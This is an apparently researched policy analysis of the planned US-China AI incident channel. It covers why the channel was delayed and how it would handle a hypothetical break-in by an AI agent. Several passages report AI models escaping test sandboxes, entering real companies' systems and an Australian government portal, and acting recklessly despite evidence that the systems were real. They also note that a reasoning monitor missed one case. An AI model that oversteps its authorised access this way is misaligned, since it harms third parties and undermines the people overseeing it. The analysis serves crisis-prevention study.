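This was more than the September texts contained. The word "promptly" implies some urgency, although he gave no number of hours. "Its models" suggests that the country where a model was made would send the warning, which the September texts did not specify. Both details come from one minister's description, and China had published nothing similar. A week later, it was still not public who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

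Three news outlets described the channel's status slightly differently, but none reported that it was already usable. Newsroom America listed it among the things Bessent expected. The Straits Times, using a Reuters report, wrote that the two sides had agreed to establish it. Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, wrote in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) that they were establishing it.

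The first item on Bessent's list, testing before release, was the most ambitious. Such testing gives a laboratory a chance to discover that a model can break into computer networks while the laboratory still controls every copy. This matters most for open-source models, which nobody can recall after release. Washington therefore had good reason to want Chinese companies to test carefully.

The US government was asking for something it did not require at home. Bessent had told Axios in October that the government's reviews of new models were voluntary, although the administration reserved the right to intervene if a laboratory went ahead despite safety concerns. He thought the responsibility lay with the people in the laboratories. When Axios asked him about AI executives who warned that they could lose control of their models, he said "they should slow down". A Chinese official could fairly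 question what counted as American best practice if American companies were free to ignore it.

Sharing tests is also difficult because a thorough test of whether a model can attack a bank has to include realistic attacks on banks. A government that hands over such a test also reveals which weaknesses it is worried about. The two countries could more easily exchange general methods, such as how many attempts to give a model or how to check whether it is performing below its ability. Bessent's phrase "best practices" could cover a very modest exchange of this kind.

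He told his audience that they "should harbor no illusions about the differences" and that the two governments' interests would not always coincide.

### Whether the November round took place

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The meeting was warm, with hand-holding and a brief hug, but the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). China went ahead with the meeting even though the US Commerce Department had further restricted its access to advanced chips three days earlier, including chips in data centres abroad where Chinese companies can rent computing power.

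The two leaders discussed AI, including in the understanding on military decisions that Bessent described. If the "next exchange" in the September texts meant a conversation between the presidents, as Yonhap supposed, it took place on time.

It is much less clear whether officials held a session of the new dialogue. On 17 November EconoTimes still described the talks as due that month. As of 21 November 2026 there was no public report that a separate round had taken place or that the incident channel was in operation. Officials may have met privately in Shenzhen, since Bessent was there, and the talks could still take place in the nine days left in November.

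Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, during the G20 summit at Trump's golf club in Miami. It will be their fourth meeting of 2026, and Bessent said in his November speech that American and Chinese leaders had never met so often in a single year. A 21 November AsiaOne report suggests that the meeting will have to settle the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, which the leaders extended by two months from its original expiry on 10 November. The report lists no AI agenda items for Miami.

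## Why no AI crisis line followed the Geneva meeting for more than two years

Twenty-eight months passed between the Geneva meeting and the agreement to set up an incident channel, the first eight under Biden and the other twenty under Trump. The idea of a line was available almost from the start. A June 2024 proposal in Lawfare described a hypothetical case in which an American drone loses contact with its swarm in the South China Sea and the US military is eager to tell China's armed forces that the drone's actions are unintended. Under the proposal, the two governments could open a dedicated channel for such messages or add AI to their existing crisis links.

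Biden's officials may never have asked Beijing for an AI crisis line. Their public statements around the Geneva meeting contain no such request, and Bessent's proposal in New York in September 2026 seems to be the first formal one. Participants and analysts have blamed the delay on the change of government in Washington, the dispute over chips, China's distrust of crisis channels, badly matched delegations, the lack of a shared understanding of what counts as an AI incident, and weak interest in the danger.

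### What the 2026 agreement can test

A cause that was still present when Trump and Xi agreed to the channel was not enough on its own to prevent one at that point. It may still have delayed the channel, or it may have been enough to prevent one in 2024 if it was stronger then or combined with something else. A cause that had gone by 2026 is only a possible explanation, because much else had changed too.

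This is a single case, and neither government has published its negotiators' instructions. Most of the evidence about motives therefore comes from interviews with Americans, some of whom have their own record to defend.

There is also some doubt about what the two governments agreed to. On 24 September, the day before the White House published its fact sheet, a *New York Times* reporter asked Guo Jiakun whether China had accepted an emergency line for AI safety incidents, as Bessent had said. Guo referred the reporter to what China had already published about the trade talks and to the responsible department, according to Yicai's *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线* (2026). China's 26 September list did include the channel. Four days later, Prescott wrote in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (2026) that the hotline might be only an arrangement for Bessent and He Lifeng to pick up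 their phones in a crisis.

In October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the US Senate's commerce committee, proposed a secure line to Beijing modelled on the one to Moscow, as IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* (2026) reported. She evidently did not think the September agreement was enough. A cause that did not prevent the agreement may still prevent the line from opening.

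### The change of government

An election can stop work on a crisis line even if no one opposes it. Such a line takes months to design, and Chinese officials had little reason to settle the details with Americans who might be out of office by January 2025. The second round of talks promised in August 2024 never took place, and Chhabra's White House post ended with Biden's presidency. Sullivan had urged the incoming team to continue the dialogue. In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, he describes that team's view of AI as "far more laissez-faire" than his own.

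But Xi accepted the statement on human control of nuclear weapons eleven days after the US election, when he knew Biden was leaving. Sullivan calls it "a breaking of the seal" because it showed that the two governments could agree on something about AI. The statement was easier to conclude with an outgoing president than a hotline would have been, because it ended a year of negotiation and needed no staff afterwards.

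The United States did not change presidents in 2026, so the comparison cannot rule out the election as a cause of the delay. A new administration might need six months to fill posts and review its China policy, but Trump had been in office for almost sixteen months when he and Xi agreed to a new AI dialogue. For most of that time, the obstacle must have been what his officials wanted or what Beijing would accept.

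### Chips

The Chinese delegates in Geneva turned the conversation to export controls, which the Americans had already said they would not negotiate. The dispute could have blocked a crisis line in two ways. Beijing may have withheld cooperation on safety in the hope of trading it for chips. Or the controls may have convinced Chinese officials that American warnings about AI were another attempt to hold China back, in which case they would have distrusted a hotline whatever Washington offered in return.

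A commentary in The Diplomat, published soon after the Geneva talks, described a possible exchange in which China would make credible safety commitments and devote computing power to testing its models, and in return would get the advanced chips it needed. Singer says Washington rejected "chips for safety" in 2024 and should reject it again, but he does not say who had offered it. In its readout from Geneva, China complained about American restrictions without making any form of cooperation conditional on their removal.

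Distrust is a better-supported explanation. Sullivan said Chinese officials saw American proposals for limits as a trap. The Diplomat's commentary also pointed out that on the day of the Geneva talks Biden announced steep tariff increases on Chinese goods, including a rise to more than 100 per cent on electric vehicles. Since car tariffs have little to do with AI safety, a Chinese official could reasonably have concluded that American restrictions would continue however carefully China tested its models.

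The Americans had a similar suspicion. According to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, Washington came to believe that China had outmanoeuvred it in earlier negotiations over cybersecurity and China's entry into the World Trade Organization. On this view, Beijing habitually pleads that it is behind and obtains concessions to catch up. Remler, who was in Geneva, advised the Trump administration to approach AI diplomacy with "clear-eyed expectations".

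The dispute over chip controls continued in September 2026. Looser controls were among Xi's main requests that week, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. Greer had kept the controls out of the New York talks, as Stanciuc reported, and China agreed to the channel anyway. Distrust had also grown for other reasons. In April the White House science office had accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, reported both the theft accusations and the proposal for an alert system.

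So the chip dispute was not enough on its own to prevent an agreement, though it had changed since 2024, which weakens the comparison. By May 2026 Trump had announced that American companies could sell certain chips to China, as Fudan University noted. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (Harding, 2026), a report for the conservative Heritage Foundation, mentions that the American chipmaker Nvidia was then seeking the Chinese government's approval to sell its H200 chip. Beijing was now at least part of the obstacle to selling that chip. Congress was moving the other way, and a House committee had advanced a bill to align allied controls on chipmaking equipment with American ones.

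It probably helped that the Americans kept export controls separate from AI safety, because a delegation that can complain about chips elsewhere has less need to do so in a meeting on AI safety. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) had recommended this separation in July, along with leaving out open-source policy and China's access to American models. Kimmel also thought export controls belonged in the economic talks, where officials were already discussing them.

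The US Commerce Department issued new chip restrictions in November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. They are a different kind of evidence because they came after the agreement. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed them among the strains on the détente. Xi nevertheless met Trump at the airport, which, according to Ng, he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that it was easier to show results in farm trade than in AI or export controls.

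So the restrictions did not stop the summit. They may have slowed work on the channel, but there is no public evidence of that.

### How Beijing thinks about crisis links

Beijing's objection to crisis links is older than the AI talks and has little to do with technology. Freeman and McFarland describe how Chinese military thinkers, over about twenty-five years, came to see a crisis as something to shape. China's armed forces now appear to aim for "effective control", which can include deliberate escalation if it leaves China in a stronger position. An officer who calls the other side early to explain what his own side is doing gives up some of that control.

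Wu Riqiang, a scholar at Tsinghua University, argues that Beijing puts secrecy and its ability to retaliate ahead of reassurance and risk reduction. Chinese leaders also think rules for encounters at sea or in the air legitimize American operations near China, which they want stopped. They see Washington's refusal to respect China's political system and "core interests" as the real cause of crises, and a hotline would not change that refusal.

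American companies are racing to build a system that can do any intellectual task, while Chinese companies, with the state's encouragement, have put more effort into applying AI to industry. A Chinese official might fear that a crisis line would make the American race look safe enough to continue, much as a seatbelt might encourage speeding. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* notes that in any negotiation China could make the related argument that American strategy is what makes the technology dangerous.

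Sullivan also points to Russia, which had opposed language on human control of nuclear weapons in international bodies. Talks between Washington and Beijing on the subject would have exposed a difference between China and its Russian partner. That helps explain why one sentence on human control took more than a year to agree. Russia's position probably mattered less for civilian AI accidents, where it had less at stake.

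Beijing has nonetheless often agreed to set up crisis links, especially when relations needed repair. In 2007 China shot down one of its own satellites in a test and refused to let US Navy ships into Hong Kong ahead of a storm. The following February it agreed to the defence telephone link. In 2014 Washington indicted Chinese hackers and China pulled out of a joint working group on cybersecurity, but the two governments still concluded two understandings on military conduct that year. Freeman and McFarland infer that Beijing values the negotiations as diplomacy but remains doubtful about using what they produce.

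The September agreement fits this pattern well. Chinese doctrine does not seem to have changed between 2024 and 2026, so it was not enough to prevent an agreement, but it is still a good reason to doubt that anyone would answer a call.

China's habit of suspending contact also did not cause the delay, at least directly. Beijing broke off nuclear arms control talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan, but in August, by its own account, it agreed to another round of AI talks. Keeping AI with civilian officials may have protected those talks from suspension.

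### The people on each side

In 2024 an American official worried about a dangerous Chinese model had no obvious person to call. Several Chinese bodies were involved in AI safety, but none was the clear equivalent of the US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had announced in November 2023. The Cyber Security Association of China had formed an expert committee on AI safety in October 2023, according to The Diplomat, and cities including Beijing and Shanghai wanted tests for models. In February 2025 a group of Chinese research institutions launched a closer equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association. By then Trump was in office, and in June his officials removed the word "safety" from the American institute's name.

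| Role | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the 2024 talks | National Security Council and State Department | Foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania |
| Technical work on AI safety | AI Safety Institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025 | No clear lead body in 2024; China AI Safety and Development Association from 2025 |
| Leading the 2026 talks | Treasury secretary and trade representative | Vice-premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang |

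MacCarthy and Schonander, like Singer, blame the make-up of the delegations for the stalled talks in Geneva, and advise each government to pair senior officials with specialists. A mismatch between delegations could hold up a crisis line. An engineer can explain how a model might escape from a test, but a diplomat without technical staff cannot say which kinds of escape his government would want to hear about. If the diplomat raises chips, the engineer has no authority to discuss them.

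The economic officials who led the 2026 talks were no more technical, but they still produced an agreement. The absence of a technical counterpart therefore cannot have been enough to prevent one. Bessent and He had the advantage of being more senior and already meeting regularly about trade.

*A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a set of recommendations written before any such channel existed, lists four gaps in the existing US-China links: speed, expertise, protocols and resilience. Its premise is that American officials would need to reach technically capable people in China quickly. In September 2026, Kimmel thought both governments were still at an early stage of recruiting such people and working out their own positions.

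### What counts as an AI incident

Before the Geneva meeting, an American official told The Washington Post that the talks would focus on "how both sides define risk and safety", but no shared definition emerged. Without one, negotiators would struggle to specify what should trigger use of a crisis line, and either government could suspect the other of planning to report only what suited it.

The proposals covered very different events. Besides the lost drone, the one in Lawfare described an AI system from a civilian laboratory in a third country that starts gathering money on the world's stock markets and trying to get into critical infrastructure. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* included a case in which criminals steal an advanced model and spread copies around the world. A navy would deal with the drone, market regulators with the trading, and police or intelligence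 agencies with the theft. Two governments could therefore agree in general that they wanted a line for AI incidents while having different kinds of line in mind.

The two governments also use the same words differently. When Xi called in July 2026 for AI that was "secure and controllable", he might have meant systems that do not harm their users. Kimmel notes that in cybersecurity such phrases can also mean protecting a country's own technology from foreigners. An agreement to report "loss of control" might therefore lead Washington to expect reports of a runaway AI agent and Beijing to expect reports of foreign interference in its networks.

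Open-source models are another likely source of disagreement. Bessent regards powerful Chinese ones as a hazard, but Clement Delangue, who runs the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that one had helped his company defend itself. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face that summer, and his staff used an open Chinese model after the safeguards on closed American models blocked their defensive work, Roytburg reports. In *China US launch AI dialogue*, a newsletter issue on Chinese reactions, one expert discusses incident reporting and crisis communication but warns against making AI security "an all-purpose justification" for treating open models and scientific exchange as threats. Washington might want to be warned about the release of a powerful open model that Beijing might see no reason to report.

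The lack of a published definition did not prevent the two governments from agreeing to the channel. Washington and Moscow also left "time of emergency" undefined in their 1963 memorandum. Negotiators can leave a definition until later, but then they have to argue about it during the first incident.

In 2026 the two governments had real cases to discuss. Prescott recounts that in the week of Xi's visit to Washington, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models after one broke out of a secure test environment and acted on the internet without permission. Other OpenAI agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways. On 17 September, three days before the New York talks began, AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) described warnings from a joint group of American and Chinese specialists that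 if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, either government might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. According to the report, the group's dialogue helps inform official discussions, but there is no sign that this warning influenced Bessent or He.

### Who wanted to talk, and when

Sullivan believes that Xi and Wang accepted in principle at Woodside that AI required some form of cooperation. But he says their sense of urgency was "considerably lower than ours" and that they expected the process to take a long time. This would have delayed a line even without the other disputes, because a government has little reason to staff an office around the clock for a danger it thinks is years away.

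After January 2025 the lack of interest was on the American side. China suggested cooperation on AI in Busan that October, and nothing came of it. As late as May 2026 Aalok Mehta of CSIS, a Washington think tank, said there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI. He said they saw a winner-take-all race, so their priority was to speed up. An official who believes this has a reason to avoid even a modest dialogue, because China might use it to ask the United States, as the leader, to slow down.

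Sullivan is a critic of the administration he describes, but other talks support his account. In November 2025, days after Busan, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met his Chinese counterpart and announced that the two countries would set up military channels. Trump's officials were therefore willing to discuss crisis links with China while they were not holding talks on AI risk.

The three occasions on which a line might have come up look like this:

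| Occasion | Washington | Beijing | Chip dispute | Result on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Wanted to discuss extreme risks | Wanted to discuss export controls | Present | One meeting |
| Busan, October 2025 | Little interest | Suggested cooperation | Present | None |
| New York and Washington, September 2026 | Proposed incident notifications | Agreed to a channel | Present | Agreement to set up a channel |

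The table may overstate how helpful Beijing's offer in Busan was, since cooperation on AI could have meant access to technology. Even so, of the three occasions, September 2026 was the first when both governments wanted something a channel could provide.

The timing suggests that Mythos, the model Anthropic introduced in April, led the Trump administration to want a channel it had shown no sign of wanting a year earlier. Bessent was alarmed after meeting the heads of large banks about the banks' weaknesses, and he advised colleagues that the government should review future models before release. On the Sunday before Trump's trip to Beijing, a senior official told reporters that "we should establish a channel of communication on that matter", though its form was still undecided.

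These officials could talk to China without trusting it. Jeannette Chu, formerly the senior export control officer at the US embassy in Beijing, told an audience in July that dialogue was a matter of "self-preservation", because it showed Americans what China was doing and where it was vulnerable (reported in Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). An official who sees AI as a race can accept that argument, but not an appeal for both countries to slow down together.

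There is less evidence of a change in Beijing, and much of it comes from Americans. Sullivan said in May that China's urgency had "gone up", but he had been out of government for more than a year. Remler said many Chinese technologists had been impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", which could mean fear of falling behind as easily as fear of an accident. Singer's evidence is more concrete. Shanghai AI Lab, a leading Chinese research institute, had developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to his company's. An essay in May from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, an old and well-respected foreign policy institute, named AI as an area where the two countries needed "constructive strategic stability", but that phrase is used for the whole relationship and does not amount to a call for an emergency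 line.

Cyberattacks may also have been an easier subject than the ones officials had tried in Geneva. Kimmel asked seven former American officials who had joined talks with China to rate twelve possible topics for an AI dialogue. They gave only two topics, nuclear risk and the use of new models to repair flaws in open-source software, a better than even chance of progress. The sample was small, and all seven were Kimmel's own contacts. But the second topic is close to what had alarmed Bessent, and both countries run much of the same software.

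Low interest in the danger of AI is a more convincing explanation for the first year than Trump's dislike of regulation, because only the level of interest changed, just before the talks resumed. On 22 September, two days after Bessent put his proposal to He, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of his summit with Xi, he wrote that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. His hostility to rules was therefore compatible with accepting an alert channel.

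A rival explanation is that the two governments mainly wanted something to announce. Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, they were trying to preserve a trade truce, and leaders want results from a state visit. Kimmel had warned that both sides might have reasons "to want to talk but do nothing", such as adding to a short list of results or looking responsible. The Busan meeting counts somewhat against this explanation, since it was also friendly and both sides wanted results, yet it produced nothing on AI. Most likely the friendlier relationship made an agreement easier to reach, and alarm about cyberattacks gave Washington a reason to ask for this channel.

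If Chinese leaders now fear the same accidents that Bessent fears, their negotiators have a reason to accept duties that require them to give up some secrecy. If they agreed mostly for the sake of the visit, they will raise their older objections again as soon as American officials ask what China would have to report and how quickly.

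## How the incident channel would handle an emergency

In a hypothetical case, an American AI company tests a new agent on a Friday night in December by having it try to break into the computers of an invented power company. Someone has mistakenly left the test machines connected to the internet. At 9 p.m. in California, which is Saturday afternoon in Beijing, the agent enters the network of a real electricity company in southern China. Nobody in Washington ordered the break-in or knows about it.

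An emergency involving agents that nobody controls would be an obvious use for the incident channel, since Bessent said the New York talks had covered such agents. But the channel was still only a plan in November. The Shenzhen summit added little beyond Trump's remark, quoted in *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails".

### The test incidents of 2026

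Four American companies disclosed in 2026 that their models had entered real systems during tests. The first was OpenAI, which said on 21 July that several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had left a test environment without human direction and entered Hugging Face's live systems, according to Xinhua's *Why U.S. AI models keep "breaking out"* (2026). In early August, Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems during a security test. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered the systems of three companies.

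Anthropic published the most detail. After OpenAI's disclosure, it reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three break-ins, the earliest from April (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In each case a Claude model had instructions describing a simulation without internet access, but the test machines were online. One model got into a database holding several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 real systems installed it. The third scanned about 9,000 targets and entered one company's application, then stopped after identifying the target as real. In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth break-in, from January.

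None of these disclosures identifies a Chinese victim, but an agent that scans thousands of internet addresses will not necessarily stay within one country.

In the closest real case to the hypothetical one, the victim was the Australian government. On 19 June an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending entered a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Its security team had documented the break-in by 12 August and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days later, three months after the break-in, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

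The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach "obviously unacceptable" (Gulf News, *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach 'obviously unacceptable'*, 2026). He complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about the late disclosure and described the case in a speech at the United Nations (Hollingworth, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*, 2026). No government is publicly known to have notified another about any of these incidents. Where a warning is on record, the company sent it directly to the victim.

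### From the break-in to the reply

The timetable below assumes that people on both sides work quickly. Its last column shows which of the seven requirements for a crisis channel each step depends on.

| Hour | Washington | Beijing | Step | Requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Saturday, midnight | Saturday, 1 pm | The agent enters the Chinese network | None |
| 5 | 5 am | 6 pm | The electricity company notices an intruder with an American address | None |
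| 6 | 6 am | 7 pm | The AI company detects the break-in and stops the agent | Triggers |
| 9 | 9 am | 10 pm | The AI company tells the US government | Contact points |
| 12 | Noon | Sunday, 1 am | Officials decide to notify China | Triggers, authority to act |
| 13 | 1 pm | 2 am | Washington sends a message and Beijing receives it | Message content, secure link, contact points, regular practice |
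| Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Beijing replies | Duty to answer, authority to act |

Detection within six hours would be fast, given that Anthropic did not find its January break-in until August. Anthropic's runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, so without a working alarm the agent could still be inside the Chinese network when Washington sends its message. Anthropic has since tested monitors that block such behaviour as it happens, and reports that they catch it reliably. But a monitor that checks a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed one of the break-ins, because the reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated.

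The victim may not notice the intrusion either. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not detected the activity. If the Chinese electricity company also missed it, there would be no emergency that weekend, though an engineer who found the traces in March might take them for espionage. It would be more dangerous if, as in the timetable, the Chinese side found the intruder before any American official knew there was one.

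None of the seven requirements covers detection. The closest is an agreed trigger, because the two governments would have to decide when the time allowed for a notice begins. No public text specifies whether Bessent's "promptly" means promptly after the break-in or promptly after the company learns of it. In OpenAI's Australian case, the two may have been almost eight weeks apart.

At nine on Saturday morning the company's head of security has to decide whom to call. The Treasury led the talks with China, but the government's specialists in testing AI work for the Commerce Department. Neither of the September texts names an office or requires a company to report anything. In *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Al-Sayed (2026) considers this reliance on companies to come forward a basic limit of using the nuclear risk reduction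 centres as a model. Those centres carry notices about what governments do with their own weapons. With AI, the company has the facts, US regulation is light, and some of the recent break-ins became public only because companies reported them.

The company would also have reasons to wait, so three hours is optimistic. Its lawyers would want to know what the agent had taken before anyone admitted to entering a Chinese power network. In July, Anthropic told the victims four days after it began its review. OpenAI emailed the Australians about four weeks after documenting the case.

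By noon, officials have to decide whether the break-in is serious enough to report. The agent has copied passwords and network diagrams but switched nothing off. Bessent wanted notices of national security events, but no public text defines what counts as one. An official could therefore reasonably decide that the company had made a mistake and should apologise.

The reporting threshold matters because models misbehave in tests far more often than they cause harm. According to Xinhua, the British government's AI Security Institute tested seven models under deliberately permissive conditions and recorded 19 actions that clearly exceeded the limits of the tests, but found no evidence of real-world harm. If Washington reported every such action, Chinese duty officers would soon stop paying attention. A narrower trigger, such as unauthorised entry into real systems in the other country, would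 produce few notices. When Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, it found the same four break-ins and no others as severe.

However, a trigger limited to networks would miss some very dangerous events. In the spring of 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report, which wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* (Biddle, 2026) recounts a CNN report that the American military quickly prepared to intercept the ship by force. No model had entered a Chinese system, and it is hard to imagine Washington volunteering the story to Beijing.

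China might want other triggers. Lonergan (2026) observes in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that China regards AI partly as a danger to the security of the regime and the Communist Party. If an American model flooded Chinese websites with political messages, Beijing might consider it an emergency while Washington might consider it free speech.

It is also unclear who could authorise the notice. The official in charge would need engineers to confirm that the agent had stopped. He would also have to ask the intelligence agencies whether they had their own operation in that network, because a truthful notice about the agent would lead Chinese investigators to search the network. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (2026) argues that neither government has an institution that combines the technical capacity to evaluate models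 with authority over national security. On that Saturday, officials from several agencies would therefore have to agree on the notice by telephone.

Washington sends its message an hour later. AsiaOne reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University has proposed a military hotline on which one government could tell the other that an unusual AI operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. After 13 hours, Washington could probably say with confidence only that the cause was still under investigation.

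Anthropic's own account shows why an early explanation is risky. In July the company described its models' break-ins as closer to operational failures than to a problem with the models, which it thought had mistaken real systems for simulated ones. In September it withdrew part of that explanation, saying it now thought the models had acted recklessly and disregarded evidence that their surroundings were real. The early judgement was honest, but if Washington had sent Beijing both explanations, a suspicious reader might have thought the Americans had changed their story.

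A first message would do better to give only facts the Chinese side can use: when the agent entered, which addresses it came from, what it copied and whether it has stopped. The message would have to be sent over a secure link, because anyone who intercepted it would learn how to break into a Chinese electricity company that had not yet fixed the weakness. No public text specifies a link or what a message would contain.

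An emergency message could reach Beijing in the middle of the night. OpenAI's email to the Australians arrived at 2.42 am in an inbox for security tips from the public, and staff noticed it almost 36 hours later during a daily check, according to Information Age. A round-the-clock contact point would avoid that delay, but the September texts do not specify one for Beijing. He Lifeng's officials negotiated the channel, while the foreign ministry's arms control department has formal responsibility for AI, and neither runs the electricity grid. Without regular practice, a duty officer may not know whether an AI notice justifies waking a vice-premier.

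Meanwhile, the electricity company has known about the intruder for eight hours. Jiang warns that defensive AI might respond to suspicious activity automatically, and that the other side could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. Al-Sayed adds that civilian networks can be entangled with military and nuclear command systems, and that the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review suggests the United States might answer some non-nuclear strategic attacks with nuclear weapons. A break-in at an electricity company falls far short of that threshold, but Chinese officials would not initially know how far the intruder had gone.

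The two governments have published less about the reply than about any other step. Neither September text requires one, and the Chinese leadership may take days to decide on a response, as with the older links. In a useful reply, China would say that the Chinese company had shut the intruder out and that China was not preparing to retaliate.

### How much a notice would change

Suppose Chinese officials think the break-in is 60 per cent likely to be a deliberate American attack and 40 per cent likely to be an accident. They also believe that Washington would send a notice after 80 per cent of accidents, and after 30 per cent of attacks to delay the Chinese response. These figures are invented to illustrate the value and limits of a notice.

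Out of 100 such break-ins, the officials would expect this:

| | Notice | Silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Accident | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

If a notice arrives, the officials are in one of the 50 cases in the first column. Of these, 18 are attacks, so the probability of an attack falls from 60 to 36 per cent. If no notice arrives, they are in one of the other 50 cases, of which 42 are attacks, so the probability rises to 84 per cent. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising a probability when new evidence arrives.

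A notice is informative only because innocent senders are more likely than attackers to send one. If attackers also sent notices 80 per cent of the time, 48 of the 60 attacks would come with one, as would 32 of the accidents. The probability of an attack after a notice would then be 48 out of 80, or 60 per cent, the same as the officials' initial estimate. An attacker can easily send a false denial, so a message that only says the incident was an accident should not reassure Beijing much.

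Verification helps by giving an attacker more to lose from sending a false notice. Suppose the notice must list every machine the agent entered and every password it copied, so that the Chinese company can check the list against its own records and lock the intruder out. An attacker who sent an accurate list would lose his access. If that reduced the share of attacks with such a notice from 30 to 5 per cent, while the share of accidents with one stayed at 80 per cent, a notice would lower the probability of an attack to about 9 per cent.

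Even 36 per cent is high for an attack on a power network. A Chinese leader who heard that figure would probably still put his cyber forces on alert, but he would have more reason to wait a few hours before retaliating.

The 84 per cent figure assumes that Washington would have reported most accidents in time, but Washington can report only what it knows, and in 2026 companies often took weeks or months to find their own break-ins. If notices follow within a day after only 10 per cent of accidents and 4 per cent of attacks, silence should raise the officials' estimate of the chance of an attack from 60 per cent to only about 62 per cent. If they believe the channel works as advertised, they will still raise it to 84 per cent and treat an accident that nobody in Washington has heard of as a probable attack. Announcing a channel before companies have to report quickly could therefore make some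 accidents more dangerous.

An unused channel also gives neither side any experience from which to estimate these rates, so officials would have no record by which to judge the first message on a line that has been silent for three years. Routine notices about minor incidents would build that record, because each government could compare them with what it found in its own systems. Officials who had received twenty accurate notices would have reason to believe the next one.

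Public disclosures also help by changing how suspicious officials are before a notice arrives. Xinhua's August analysis of the American break-ins discussed technical errors and quoted experts who suspected commercial hype. In an article published by Tsinghua University's international security centre, CISS, Xiao Qian cited the Hugging Face case as a reason for sustained contact between the governments. Four days before Trump spoke of guardrails, the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations, as jacquesthibs reports. Chinese officials who have read these pieces know that such accidents happen. If their suspicion started at 30 per cent, the original kind of notice would lower it to about 14 per cent.

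### Proposals for the design

Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, cited Cold War contacts between Washington and Moscow as an example of crisis communication. According to EconoTimes, he argued that the United States and China still have no shared criteria for when an incident warrants a notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical event for an attack. In the December case, shared criteria would have shortened the discussion at noon. An understanding about responses might have helped more, if it led the government receiving a notice to hold off retaliating while it checked the details.

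Kyle Chan of Brookings was more cautious, suggesting that cooperation might start with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive. He warned that distrust could get in the way. Before the September talks, he had told reporters that his expectations were "very low", according to The Next Web's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports*. The same report quotes Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, who saw some room for exchanging information about AI incidents. Such exchanges would not provide a contact available at all hours, but they could build a track record that makes a later notice believable.

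Kelly and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, argued as the September summit ended that Washington and Beijing need to be in the habit of talking before the first AI crisis. The institute also runs CATALINK, a project to build a resilient global communications system for preventing conflicts or keeping them from escalating. Zhao, an expert interviewed for the project's *CATALINK China* (2024), said that China prefers private, direct, bilateral contact when it wants to defuse a crisis, and uses multilateral forums mainly for publicity. Without a direct channel, it often turns to third parties. That favours a bilateral line for AI incidents, with a mutually acceptable third country as a fallback.

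Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, have made more detailed proposals. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* describes a lightweight but formal way for the two governments to notify each other of incidents and share information. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing dialogue based partly on the 1998 maritime safety talks. They think Washington and Beijing can keep such a dialogue going if the meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in it.

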